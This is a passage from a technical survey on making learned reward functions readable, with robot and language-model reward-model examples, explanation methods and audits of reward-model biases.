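4. The tree grows by adding the question that most improves the fit. The method then removes questions that contribute too little to justify a larger tree.

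Bewley and Lecue collected choices from 62 people on four simulated tasks. The resulting rewards worked for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole, but failed for crossing a maze and driving a car to a goal. The fault is visible in the car's tree, which penalises leaving a narrow corridor and, within it, can reward facing away from the goal. The car had always started facing right, and most successful runs in the data went straight ahead, so the method learned to reward a common route as if it were part of the aim. Bewley and Lecue diagnosed this themselves and did not test whether the participants could.

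To measure how much accuracy trees lose, Bewley and colleagues compared them with neural networks on three simulated aircraft tasks. They expressed each learned reward's loss as a percentage of the gap in performance between a policy trained on the true reward and one that acts at random. The median loss with trees was 12 per cent for joining another aircraft in formation, 4 per cent for chasing it and 5 per cent for landing. With networks it was 0, −3 and 1 per cent (a negative loss means doing better than with the true reward). The trees had about 20 leaves, few enough to read in full. One had learned the altitude limit of 50 but not the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, since the lowest distance in any of its rules was 43.3. A simulated judge supplied all the preferences, so the losses with real people may differ.

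These results date from 2021 and 2022. In much of the newer work on readable rewards for robots, language models write the reward as code.

### Named scores for language models

People can rate the quality of a language model's replies, which no sensor can measure. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each reply 19 named scores, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The scores are fitted to datasets of rated replies. A small neural network weights them according to the prompt, so safety can count for a lot in a dangerous request and for little in a maths problem. The weights sum to 1, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

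For any one reply, a reader can see which qualities earned the reward. But the weights change with the prompt, so there is no single list of them to inspect, and each score still comes from an opaque network. Wang and colleagues found that most of the scores were highly correlated with verbosity, so a high score for helpfulness could partly be a reward for length. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, which brought the overall correlation in their dataset to zero, but long replies may still score higher on individual prompts.

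The named scores did not reduce accuracy at the time. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks replies correctly, ArmoRM scored 89.0 and the opaque model it grew out of scored 83.6. ArmoRM has since fallen behind Skywork, an opaque model of the same size, scoring 66.5 to Skywork's 71.8 on the newer RewardBench 2. ArmoRM also needs separate ratings for each quality, which are expensive. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) reduces that expense by collecting only the ratings that should teach the model most.

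### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder does without these ratings. It is a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model called SARM. They kept the first half of a language model's layers, passed the activity at the end of the reply through the autoencoder, and calculated the reward as

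r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

where z is how strongly a feature is active and w is its weight. This is the coffee robot's formula with many more terms. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one reply.

That version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than Skywork and every other model in the comparison. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, which suggests that the features contribute to accuracy. The other models differ in size and design, so the comparison cannot show exactly how much accuracy is lost by making the reward function readable, but it gives no sign of a large loss. People can also edit the weights. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature, which raised the rewards of safe replies to safety-related prompts and left other rewards largely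 unchanged.

The feature names are less reliable than the arithmetic. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the names after reading passages that activate each feature. One feature with a positive weight is named "Ethical considerations", but one of the three passages that Zhang and colleagues print for it is a stock closing line inviting further questions. Someone who reads only the name would conclude that the model rewards ethics, when it may partly be rewarding a polite ending.

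Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, checked for this kind of mistake and found that features that seemed to detect good reasoning were largely detecting finished solutions. They trained an autoencoder on reasoning that had earned high or low rewards, and a small set of its features separated the two groups well. But three superficial cues also separated them fairly well: length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether the answer was in a box. The answer was boxed in 99 per cent of the high-reward solutions and 69 per cent of the others.

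A robot's reward function can have the same problem. A feature named "distance from person" might measure only the distance from the torso and ignore an outstretched hand. A team can check whether a feature matches its name by testing it on examples where the named quality and the suspected cue differ, such as an unethical reply with a polite ending, or a hand near the cup while the body is far away.

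### Reward code written by a language model

Eureka, a system from 2024, has a language model write the reward function as a Python program. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a run in which a simulated robot arm learns to press a button. The language model wrote eight programs from information about the task and the simulator. Eureka trained a policy on each program. The best policy succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the program that produced the best policy, gave the language model statistics on how the values of that program's terms had changed during training, and asked for a revision.

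Most such programs are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. A programmer can therefore read them much like the coffee robot's table, though the waiter would need someone to explain them. These rewards typically do far better on benchmarks than those written by people. But Eureka automates trial and error, and choosing the reward that does best under one training method risks the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found among experts. Among Eureka's successors, REvolve (2025) scored higher than Eureka in the benchmark's tests, and RDA (2026) has a model judge images of the behaviour when no task score is available.

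The coffee robot has few features and many kinds of reader, so a weighted sum is the sensible starting point. A decision tree would be worth the extra complexity if tests showed that tilt matters only near the laptop. For other systems, the choice depends on what the team can measure and who has to read the reward function.

| Form | Suitable system | Suitable reader | Accuracy | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
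| Weighted sum | Robot with a few measurable outcomes | Anyone, if they also see which paths it favours | Shi and Knox's procedure is untested | Missing features |
| Reward tree | Control task where a feature matters only in some situations | Domain expert used to thresholds, such as a pilot | Lost 4 to 12 per cent in simulation | Rules that copy habits in the data |
| Named scores | Language model with rated examples of each quality | User who wants to know which quality counted | Ahead of its opaque base in 2024, since overtaken | Scores that partly measure length |
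| Sparse autoencoder features | Language model without such ratings | Specialist who can study the passages behind each name | No loss apparent on RewardBench 2 | Names that fit only some of the passages |
| Reward code | Simulated robot that is cheap to train repeatedly | Programmer | Usually beats human-written rewards on benchmarks | Overfitting to one training method |

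## Explaining the reward function of a robot or game-playing agent

The coffee robot's four weights are easy to read, but a designer still has to decide how to present them. Sanneman and Shah (2021) sort explanations of linear rewards into two kinds. Explanations by features show what the reward measures and how much each measurement counts. With explanations by behaviour, the viewer sees what the robot does or would do and infers the reward from that.

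A new pair of paths shows how the two families differ. Path A passes over the laptop and path B goes round it. The numbers are also invented.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Upright cup | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Distance from laptop | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Distance from person | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Closeness to table | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Intended reward | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Learned reward | 0.855 | 0.798 |

People at the table would want path B, and the robot will take path A.

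### Explanations by features

The most direct explanation is the full list of learned weights, which immediately shows that the laptop's weight is zero. Sanneman and Shah point out that a full list can still fail if it is too long to keep in mind, if the reader does not understand its features, or if the reader cannot work out a plan from the weights. The last problem can arise even with four weights. The zero means that the robot ignores the laptop when choosing a route, but whether it crosses the keyboard depends on which route the other three features favour.

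A shorter display shows only some of the features. If it has room for two and the designer picks those with the largest weights, it will show the upright cup and the distance from the person, which make up 85 per cent of the total weight, but not the laptop. Picking by weight is a poor way to find errors, because a feature that the reward wrongly ignores always ranks last. Merker and colleagues instead pick features that vary unusually widely across the demonstrations, a sign that the teacher may not have been attending to them. That rule could rank the laptop first.

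The third option is to group features into broader concepts. Upright cup and closeness to the table could become "preventing spills", and the distances from the person and the laptop could become "keeping clear". The learned weights then add up to 0.70 for preventing spills and 0.30 for keeping clear, whereas the intended weights add up to 0.50 for each. A reader might notice that keeping clear has less weight than it should, but could not tell that the whole 0.30 is for the person and that the laptop has no weight. Grouping is more useful when a reward has dozens of features, or features that only an engineer would recognise. The designer should then let readers see the individual features in each group.

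### Explanations by behaviour

The robot could instead demonstrate its best path, A. Seeing coffee travel over a keyboard is more alarming than seeing a zero in a table, but the viewer has to guess the cause. The reward function may give the laptop no weight or a small one. If the other weights stay the same, path A scores highest for any laptop weight below 0.0575 / 0.70, or about 0.08. The camera may also have missed the laptop, or there may have been no room to go round it. Also showing path B and telling the viewer that it scored lower rules out only the lack of room.

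Sanneman and Shah also propose showing the worst path. Under the learned reward, the arm on this path tips the cup and moves high above the table and close to the person. It can pass the laptop at any distance. A viewer who saw several equally bad paths, some near the laptop and some far from it, might realise that distance from the laptop does not affect the reward.

A well-chosen demonstration leaves the viewer less to guess about the reward function. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a robot that makes a two-step detour round some mud. The viewer naturally imagines the direct route and infers that mud has a negative reward. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) describes a system that estimates what the viewer believes about the reward, updates the estimate after each demonstration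 or test answer, and picks the next demonstration to fill a gap in the viewer's understanding. The best scene for showing that the coffee robot ignores the laptop would be one where the arm goes straight over the keyboard even though a detour of only a few centimetres would avoid it.

When a robot meets too many situations to demonstrate them all, a policy summary shows its behaviour in the most important ones. Sanneman and Shah adopt a definition by Amir and Amir, who call a situation important if the best and worst actions lead to very different future rewards. This definition has the same weakness as picking features by weight. The learned reward penalises tilting the cup, so the summary will tend to include moments when the cup might tip. But the reward doesn't penalise passing over the laptop, so the definition gives no reason to include scenes where that happens. The designer has to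 add such scenes by hand, based on what the waiter and the laptop's owner say matters.

The definition can pick poor examples for other reasons too. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) tested a measure based on this gap in two simulated control tasks. The measure selected trajectories that had better alternatives, so it would have misled viewers who took them for examples of the best behaviour. A modified measure selected trajectories that every tested deviation made worse.

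### Breaking the reward into components

Reward decomposition combines the two families, because it explains a choice between actions in terms of the reward's features. Many systems choose actions by their Q-values. A Q-value is the total future reward that the system expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. Decomposition replaces this single number with one for each component of the reward:

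Q(s, a) = Q_upright(s, a) + Q_laptop(s, a) + Q_person(s, a) + Q_table(s, a)

The system still picks the action with the highest total, but a person can now see the parts that make up the total. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) traces the technique to Van Seijen and colleagues, who split the reward in 2017 to make learning more efficient. In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues suggested using the parts as explanations.

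For the two coffee paths, each part of the difference is the learned weight multiplied by the difference in the feature.

| Feature | A minus B | Learned weight | Part of A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright cup | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.0275 |
| Distance from laptop | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from person | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0150 |
| Closeness to table | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0150 |
| Total | | | 0.0575 |

Nearly half of path A's lead comes from a slightly steadier cup. The laptop contributes nothing, although it is the feature on which the paths differ most. With the intended weight of 0.30, it would contribute −0.21, far more than the other three features could offset. The display should include the "A minus B" column, because the laptop's contribution would also be 0 if both paths passed it at the same distance.

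A Q-value also doesn't show when the rewards will arrive. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) splits each component further by time step, up to a fixed horizon H. For the coffee robot, this could show whether path B loses reward early, as the arm swings out, or late, as it passes the person. The split leaves out later rewards, but if every reward is between −1 and 1, the omitted part is at most γᴴ / (1 − γ) in size, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a horizon of 50 steps, that is about 0.05.

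Reward decomposition needs a reward that is a sum of meaningful parts. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies it to a grasping robot arm and a landing task, and turns the parts into pictures and template sentences. If the reward is a block of code, a language model can separate the parts. In Kim, Chen and colleagues' *TalkToAgent* (2025), one language-model agent rewrites the code to return a value for each part, while others check and debug the result. This doesn't work for a reward that is a neural network, because it has no such code to rewrite. *TalkToAgent* also chooses which kind of explanation to give for each question, and with GPT-4.1 it chose correctly 96.7 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues tested the system on the control of four connected water tanks.

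### Saliency maps

A neural network that computes a reward from images may have millions of weights, none of which means anything by itself. Michaud and colleagues therefore looked for which parts of the image affect the reward. For simple grid worlds, they calculated how much the reward would change if each pixel changed slightly. For Atari games, they blurred one region at a time and recorded the effect. Both methods produce a saliency map, a picture in which the most influential areas stand out. They used the maps to form hypotheses about the reward, then tested these by editing the images by hand.

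Michaud and colleagues trained each network to predict the true reward, which should be easier than learning from inconsistent human choices. In one grid world, a goal square appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent earned 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise. To calculate the reward correctly, the network had to find the goal in the image taken before a move and check whether the agent covered it in the image taken after. The maps showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to predict 0 if a goal was visible in that image and 1 if none was, which is a simpler rule.

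Their edited images supported the guess. When they removed the goal, the reward rose to nearly 1, as if the agent had reached it. When they put goals in both corners and placed the agent on one, the reward was close to 0. With many goals in the image, it was strongly negative.

In a world with two goals, where one goal always remains visible, agents trained on the learned reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even though the rule looks as if it should fail badly there. The learned reward was near 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do.

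The maps of the game Seaquest gave similar cause for concern. The score display, which changes the moment a player earns a point, affected the learned reward more consistently than any other region. In Breakout, where the display changes one step later, the network relied mostly on the ball. Without the score display, the learned reward for Seaquest became much noisier. An agent trained on this noisier reward still earned 540 points, compared with 712 when the display was present. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, falling from 1,746 to 934, so the noisier reward may explain only part of the drop.

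The saliency maps correctly showed what the networks responded to, but they were a poor guide to how agents would behave. They mark every large change in reward as important, whereas behaviour depends on how the available options compare. In the coffee table example, a difference of only 0.0575 determines whether the arm crosses the laptop.

The warnings still matter, though. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. Their learned reward would send the agent straight to that object, and the agent would earn nothing under the true reward. A team that finds a strange rule should therefore ask what conditions in deployment could make it harmful. Michaud and colleagues also warn that their methods can miss problems, so a clean-looking map does not prove that a reward is safe.

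### Simplifying a reward before showing it

Some of the confusing detail in a learned reward does not affect which behaviour is best. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) remove as much of this detail as they can before displaying the reward. They use potential shaping, which can change how a reward looks without changing how it ranks paths that start from the same state.

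Suppose the coffee robot can deliver a cup in two moves, going either round the laptop or over it. The two invented rewards below look like different objectives.

| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to beside the laptop | 0 | −7 |
| Beside the laptop to delivery | 10 | 13 |
| Start to above the laptop | 0 | 3 |
| Above the laptop to delivery | 2 | −5 |
| Total for going round | 10 | 6 |
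| Total for going over | 2 | −2 |

Under both rewards, going round the laptop scores 8 more than carrying coffee over it, but someone who looked only at the opening moves of the second reward would think that it encourages the robot to go over. The second reward is the first plus the change in potential on each move, where the potential is 4 at the start, −3 beside the laptop, 7 above it and 0 at delivery (with no discount, to keep the sums easy). For example, the reward for moving from the start to above the laptop changes from 0 to 0 + 7 − 4 = 3. Each route's total falls by 4, the potential at the start, so the better route stays the same. The potential at the end has to be 0, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes for tasks of limited length. Otherwise, the robot could gain by choosing where to finish.

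Jenner and Gleave run this process in reverse, using a computer to search for the potentials that make the reward simplest by one of two measures. The first is the average size of the rewards, and minimising it favours sparse rewards, in which most moves earn close to nothing. The second favours smooth rewards, which change little from one move to the next.

In the coffee example, the sizes add up to 12 for the first reward and 28 for the second, but the search can reduce the sum to 8. It can do this by giving 8 for the final move of the route round the laptop, or −8 for the final move of the route over it, and 0 for everything else. The version with 8 looks like a reward for care and the version with −8 like a penalty for carelessness, but the robot would behave the same way under both. Jenner and Gleave suggest showing people several simplified versions so that they can choose the one they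 find clearest.

In a grid world of 100 squares, three kinds of shaping, including random potentials, disguised a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The search recovered a reward close to the original each time. It also worked for a reward that favoured a particular path to the goal.

Rewards learned from simulated choices and demonstrations were much harder to simplify. In the grid world, they were still difficult to understand after the search. In mountain car, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the search made the learned rewards considerably simpler but left some noise. Shaping alone could not produce that noise, because the search gave clean results when Jenner and Gleave applied it to shaped versions of the true reward. They conclude that the noise probably reflects errors in what the network learned. If so, even a noisy simplified display is useful, because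 it separates harmless complexity from faults that deserve attention.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) reports a similar limit for methods that measure the distance between two reward functions. Methods that remove shaping first do better than direct comparison when the rewards differ mainly by shaping, but not when they differ mainly by noise.

Agents may also learn differently from two rewards that have the same best policy, since shaping can make learning easier or harder. An engineer who trains an agent on the original reward may therefore get behaviour that people would not expect from the simplified one. Jenner and Gleave judged the simplified rewards from their own plots and did not test them on other readers.

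### Counterfactual trajectories

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert, 2024) automates the "what if" tests that Michaud and colleagues made by hand. A counterfactual trajectory starts from a situation that the agent encountered and continues with different actions. The reader sees both trajectories with their average rewards. If a car averages a reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the reader may suspect that the reward function penalises swerving.

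Almost any trajectory has a vast number of alternatives, so Wehner and colleagues score each pair on six criteria. They scale each criterion from 0 to 1 and take a weighted sum. The last column gives the most informative of the 30 sets of weights they tried.

| Criterion | What the search favours | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward between the two versions | 0.98 |
| Proximity | Similar positions and actions in both | 0.98 |
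| Diversity | Pairs unlike those the reader has already seen | 0.58 |
| State importance | A starting point where the policy strongly prefers some actions | 0.53 |
| Realism | A high reward for the alternative, so that a trained agent might plausibly do it | 0.30 |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories | 0.85 |

Their main search algorithm adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tests moves by playing them out at random:

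1. The algorithm takes each situation in the original trajectory as a possible starting point and builds a tree of alternative actions from it.
2. It follows a branch that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, adds a new action, and continues at random until the trajectory ends. It can stop the trajectory at any step.
3. It scores the resulting pair on the six criteria and updates its estimate for every branch on the way.
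4. After ten such rounds, it commits to the action with the best estimate and repeats the process from there.
5. Once it has an alternative for every starting point, it keeps the pair with the highest score.

A simpler algorithm deviates from the original trajectory three times and then follows the trained policy. A third picks actions at random, as a baseline.

Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations in Emergency, a grid world in which an agent rescues seven people from a burning building and can fight the fire with an extinguisher. They learned a reward function from 1,000 expert trajectories and generated pairs of trajectories to explain it. They tested the explanations on a neural network instead of people. They trained the network on 800 pairs, summarised as 46 features such as the average distance from an object. The network then predicted the rewards of unseen trajectories and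 the differences between those rewards.

The network learned most from the tree search, less from the simpler algorithm and much less from the random pairs. The tree search was also the slowest, at about 15 seconds per pair, compared with 5 for the simpler algorithm. Even with the best explanations, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was no higher than 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36 per cent of the variation. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the network may have had too few examples or lost information in the 46 features. The reward was also noisy and often gave different values to situations that looked alike.

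These results show that the pairs contain usable information about the reward, but not that people could use it. The criteria may well rank differently for people. For example, giving sparsity more weight hardly helped the network, which can compare dozens of features at once, but it might help people, who can follow only a few. The experiment also covered only one learned reward in one environment.

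The criteria also tend to make the search pass over pairs of paths that would show that the coffee robot's learned reward gives the laptop no weight. Suppose an alternative to path A differs only in keeping the arm farther from the laptop. Its learned reward is still 0.855, the same as path A's, so the pair scores 0 on validity, one of the two most heavily weighted criteria. Designers could add such pairs by varying one thing that people care about, keeping everything else the same, and showing that the reward does not change.

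*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that searches for the smallest change in an agent's actions that would have increased its reward. In its example, an hour of insulin doses received a reward of 12.8, and slightly different doses would have received 13.7. This explains how to get a higher reward under the existing reward function but does not assess whether that function is appropriate.

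*CRED* (2026) compares the behaviour that different rewards produce. The system samples several sets of weights that might be correct, finds the best trajectory under each, and asks a person which trajectory they prefer. For the coffee robot, a laptop weight of 0 would lead to path A and a weight of 0.30 to path B. The person could then see the effect of the missing laptop term, provided that the system samples laptop weights above 0.

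### Rewards based on a written description

Many newer robots get their rewards from a vision-language model, which takes a video and an instruction and returns a score. These models can make mistakes that anyone watching would catch. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that had failed to pull out a drawer, and 2 out of 5 to one that had succeeded. To investigate, the researchers asked the model to describe the videos in detail. Such a later description can show that the model misperceived an event, but the score may not have depended on what the description contains.

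In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) calculate a robot's rewards from a description of a video of its behaviour. They found that models tend to assume that the robot is following the instruction. When they gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked for rewards for "unfolding the shirt", the model wrote code that rewarded any change between frames. In their method, a vision-language model first describes the video, using a list of objects in the scene but without being told the task. In a second call, a model receives the description and the instruction, but not the video. It writes down what success would look like and scores each moment against that.

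Memmel and colleagues measured how accurately the scores ranked good, mediocre and failed attempts, on a scale from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. Asking a model directly for scores gave 0.486, and adding the success criterion raised this to 0.561. Hiding the task from the describer then lowered it to 0.457, because the descriptions left out important objects. Adding the list of objects fixed this and raised the result to 0.626. In a trial, a real robot arm was supposed to put fruit in a bowl but kept grabbing an ice cream cone. Training on these scores raised its success rate from 10 to 100 per cent in about 90 minutes.

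A reader who disagrees with a score can compare the description with the video, and then the success criterion with what people want. This should help locate the error, since the scoring stage has no other information about what happened. However, the model can describe things that did not happen, and how it turns the text into a number remains opaque. Memmel and colleagues also acknowledge that exact distances are hard to put into words. This is a serious drawback for the coffee robot, because "the arm passes near the laptop" could describe either a safe path or one that spills coffee on the keyboard.

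## Explaining and repairing the reward models of language models

Unless its builders designed it to be readable, as with ArmoRM or SARM, a reward model has no table of weights to check for zeros. It outputs only a score, and the scale differs between models. When Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models to score the same one-word answers to the same question, the average score was −30.4 for one model, 16.6 for another and 0.03 for ArmoRM.

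Comparing the scores of two replies to the same prompt tells a designer more than a single score does, but not why the scores differ. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether a MacBook has three legs or four. The correct reply, which describes a laptop with a flat base and no legs, scores 3.6. A reply that says a MacBook has four legs scores −3.1. If β is 1, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would pick the correct reply more than 99 per cent of the time. But the replies also differ in length, detail and whether they state a level of confidence, and the gap of 6.7 does not show which differences affected the scores.

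Several methods try to find out what a reward model rewards. The simplest needs only a question as input to the reward model, while others need a list of qualities to look for, or a second language model to rewrite replies.

### Scoring every possible word

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Christian and colleagues had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary contains about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

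Two models from the same developer ranked tokens very differently. One put words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other put "freedom" first, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful replies had more influence on one model, and training for helpfulness had more influence on the other.

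Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "blacks" and "homosexuals". To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used rankings from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Among more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked about 203rd for the volunteers and 6,591st on average for the reward models. The models probably learned to penalise such words because the words appear unusually often in replies that raters rejected as unsafe. The volunteers were not a representative sample, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

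The wording of the question also affected the scores. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the models' scores on average varied more between negative words than between positive ones, the reverse of the pattern for "best" and "greatest". Raters normally choose the better of two replies, not the worse, and Christian and colleagues suspect that this leaves reward models less able to tell bad replies apart, which matters most for safety. Many of the models also gave higher scores to more common words. After allowing for how positive each word was, this effect was statistically significant in eight of the ten models for "worst", five for "greatest" and two for "best".

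An audit of one reward model is a poor guide to another. The models' rankings of the EloEverything items had an average correlation of 0.55 with each other, and only 0.29 with volunteers' rankings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that some of the differences come from the language model on which each reward model was built. If so, cleaning up the preference data may not remove them.

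Most chatbot replies are also longer than one word, and a word that scores badly alone may not lower the score of a sentence that contains it. The search is best for finding suspicious words, which a designer can then test in ordinary replies.

### Measuring named features

To study ordinary replies, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used 160,800 pairs of conversations in which people had marked the one they preferred. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each conversation for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the aims of the training. The other 17, such as eloquence, were qualities that the reward model might have learned to reward by accident. A regression then estimated how many points each feature was worth:

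r = a + b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + … + error

Here t is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 otherwise, b is the feature's value in points, and a accounts for the effect of the prompt, which both replies share. The formula resembles the coffee robot's weighted sum, but it only approximates a reward model that already exists.

Harmlessness was worth 2.09 points and eloquence 0.81. Before the model learned from these pairs, the values were −0.85 and 1.40. With the other features equal, an eloquent harmful text would therefore have scored 2.25 points above a clumsy harmless one before this training and 1.28 points below it afterwards. A designer can see from this that the training moved the reward in the intended direction.

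Even so, in 26 per cent of pairs the trained model gave the higher score to the text that people had rejected. Revel and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo often disagreed with people about the same pairs. It agreed with the human choice in 86 per cent of the pairs where the reward model had matched that choice both before and after training, but in 34 per cent of the pairs where the reward model had failed both times. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to confusing entries in the data. The two AI systems may also share some mistakes, which would be a serious problem for methods that use one to check the other.

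The regression includes only the features on its list, so its estimate of the effect of harmlessness also includes the effect of any unlisted quality that harmless replies share. To separate the two effects, a designer has to change one quality of a reply and score it again.

### Rewriting replies

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) starts with a list of 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in the two replies being compared. It then rewrites the higher-scoring reply to be worse in that respect and the lower-scoring one to be better, changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores all 30 rewrites. If a rewrite reverses the ranking, its attribute probably mattered a good deal to the comparison.

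In an example from Jiang and colleagues, one reply declines to give out private information about a phone number, and the other tries to find details about its owner. An older and a newer reward model both scored the refusal higher. GPT-4o could reverse the older model's ranking by making the refusal less appropriate, assertive, relevant, informative or sensitive. Only the changes to informativeness and sensitivity reversed the newer model's ranking. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the newer model's ranking was better grounded because it depended less on the reply's manner. A benchmark that only counts correct rankings would not show this difference.

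The newer model also had faults. It correctly scored a refusal to help with betting on dog fights above a reply that helped, but the refusal's score went up when GPT-4o rewrote it to be disrespectful to the user. Jiang and colleagues found similar behaviour in two larger models.

The method cannot always reverse the ranking. For short replies, Jiang and colleagues could do so by rewriting either reply in 69 per cent of comparisons in one dataset and 80 per cent in another. For replies of about 800 words, they could do so in only 33 per cent. A long reply may score well for several reasons, so that no single change is enough.

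As with the coffee robot's paths, changes that leave the score the same can be just as informative, for instance if adding a factual error to a reply doesn't lower its score.

### Rewrites that change more than intended

These tests assume that a rewrite changes only one thing, but language models tend to make other changes as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make each one begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o fixed the typos too. These are the scores that a reward model called FsfairX gave to three versions of one review:

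| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues instead compare the rewrite with a second rewrite made from it. GPT-4o has fixed the typos in both, so the difference is 0, which is correct. Across the whole dataset, this estimate stayed close to 0 however many typos they added, while the simpler estimate became less and less accurate.

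They prove that rewriting twice gives the correct average effect under two conditions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score independently of the attribute under test. These conditions seem reasonable for typos but less so for helpfulness, because making a reply more helpful may add facts while making it less helpful may remove them. The side effects also cancel only on average, so the method is better at describing a reward model's general tendencies than at explaining its scores for one pair of replies.

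Reber and colleagues found that length affects several leading reward models much less than a simple comparison of long and short replies suggests, and they argue that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. However, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that problems with length persist in five high-quality reward models, along with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence. Length may affect some reward models and not others, so designers should measure its effect in their own.

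### Letting a language model look for biases

A fixed list of attributes cannot reveal a bias that nobody thought to list. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, therefore use language models to suggest what to test:

1. The designer chooses a topic, such as requests for the chatbot's political opinions. Language models write prompts and replies, and the reward model scores the replies.
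2. A language model looks for attributes that are more common in the high-scoring replies.
3. Another language model rewrites replies with and without each attribute. An attribute counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the version that has it less than half the time.
4. A language model proposes variations on the most promising attributes, and the tests start again. At the end, three different rewriters check the survivors on new prompts.

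On the topic of political opinions, the search began with spelling mistakes because one of the sampled replies happened to contain a typo. These mistakes lowered the reward by 0.40 and repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91. The search ended with triple spaces, which few designers would have thought to list. They raised the reward by 0.41, although the judge picked replies with triple spaces only 3 per cent of the time.

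Wang and colleagues searched 20 topics for biases in a Skywork reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They found 17 candidate biases and confirmed ten of them on unseen prompts. The most worrying result came from a manual follow-up. In the search, they had found that quotations attributed to officials raised the reward for answers to questions about made-up events. They suspected a broader problem and tested invented details in general. These raised the reward by 2.5 points, although the judge picked the responses containing them only 16 per cent of the time.

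The search is likely to miss attributes that almost none or almost all of the sampled replies have. In 13 of the 20 topics, it found no attributes that passed its checks, but the reward model may still be flawed on those topics.

### Training a model to explain the reward

Testing many attributes on every new pair is slow. RewardExplainer, the system that He and colleagues describe, uses the results of such tests to train a small language model, which can then explain a new pair in one step. For the FsfairX reward model, the best version used Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. The training works as follows:

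1. GPT-4o writes short explanations for 4,825 pairs of replies, and the small model learns to imitate them. Each explanation names one behaviour that the higher-scoring reply shows more clearly, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".
2. For 4,000 pairs, the small model writes several sets of candidate explanations.
3. Another language model finds the phrases that show the behaviour and makes two rewrites. In the add test, it puts the behaviour into the lower-scoring reply, whose reward should rise. In the remove test, it takes the behaviour out of the higher-scoring reply, whose reward should fall.
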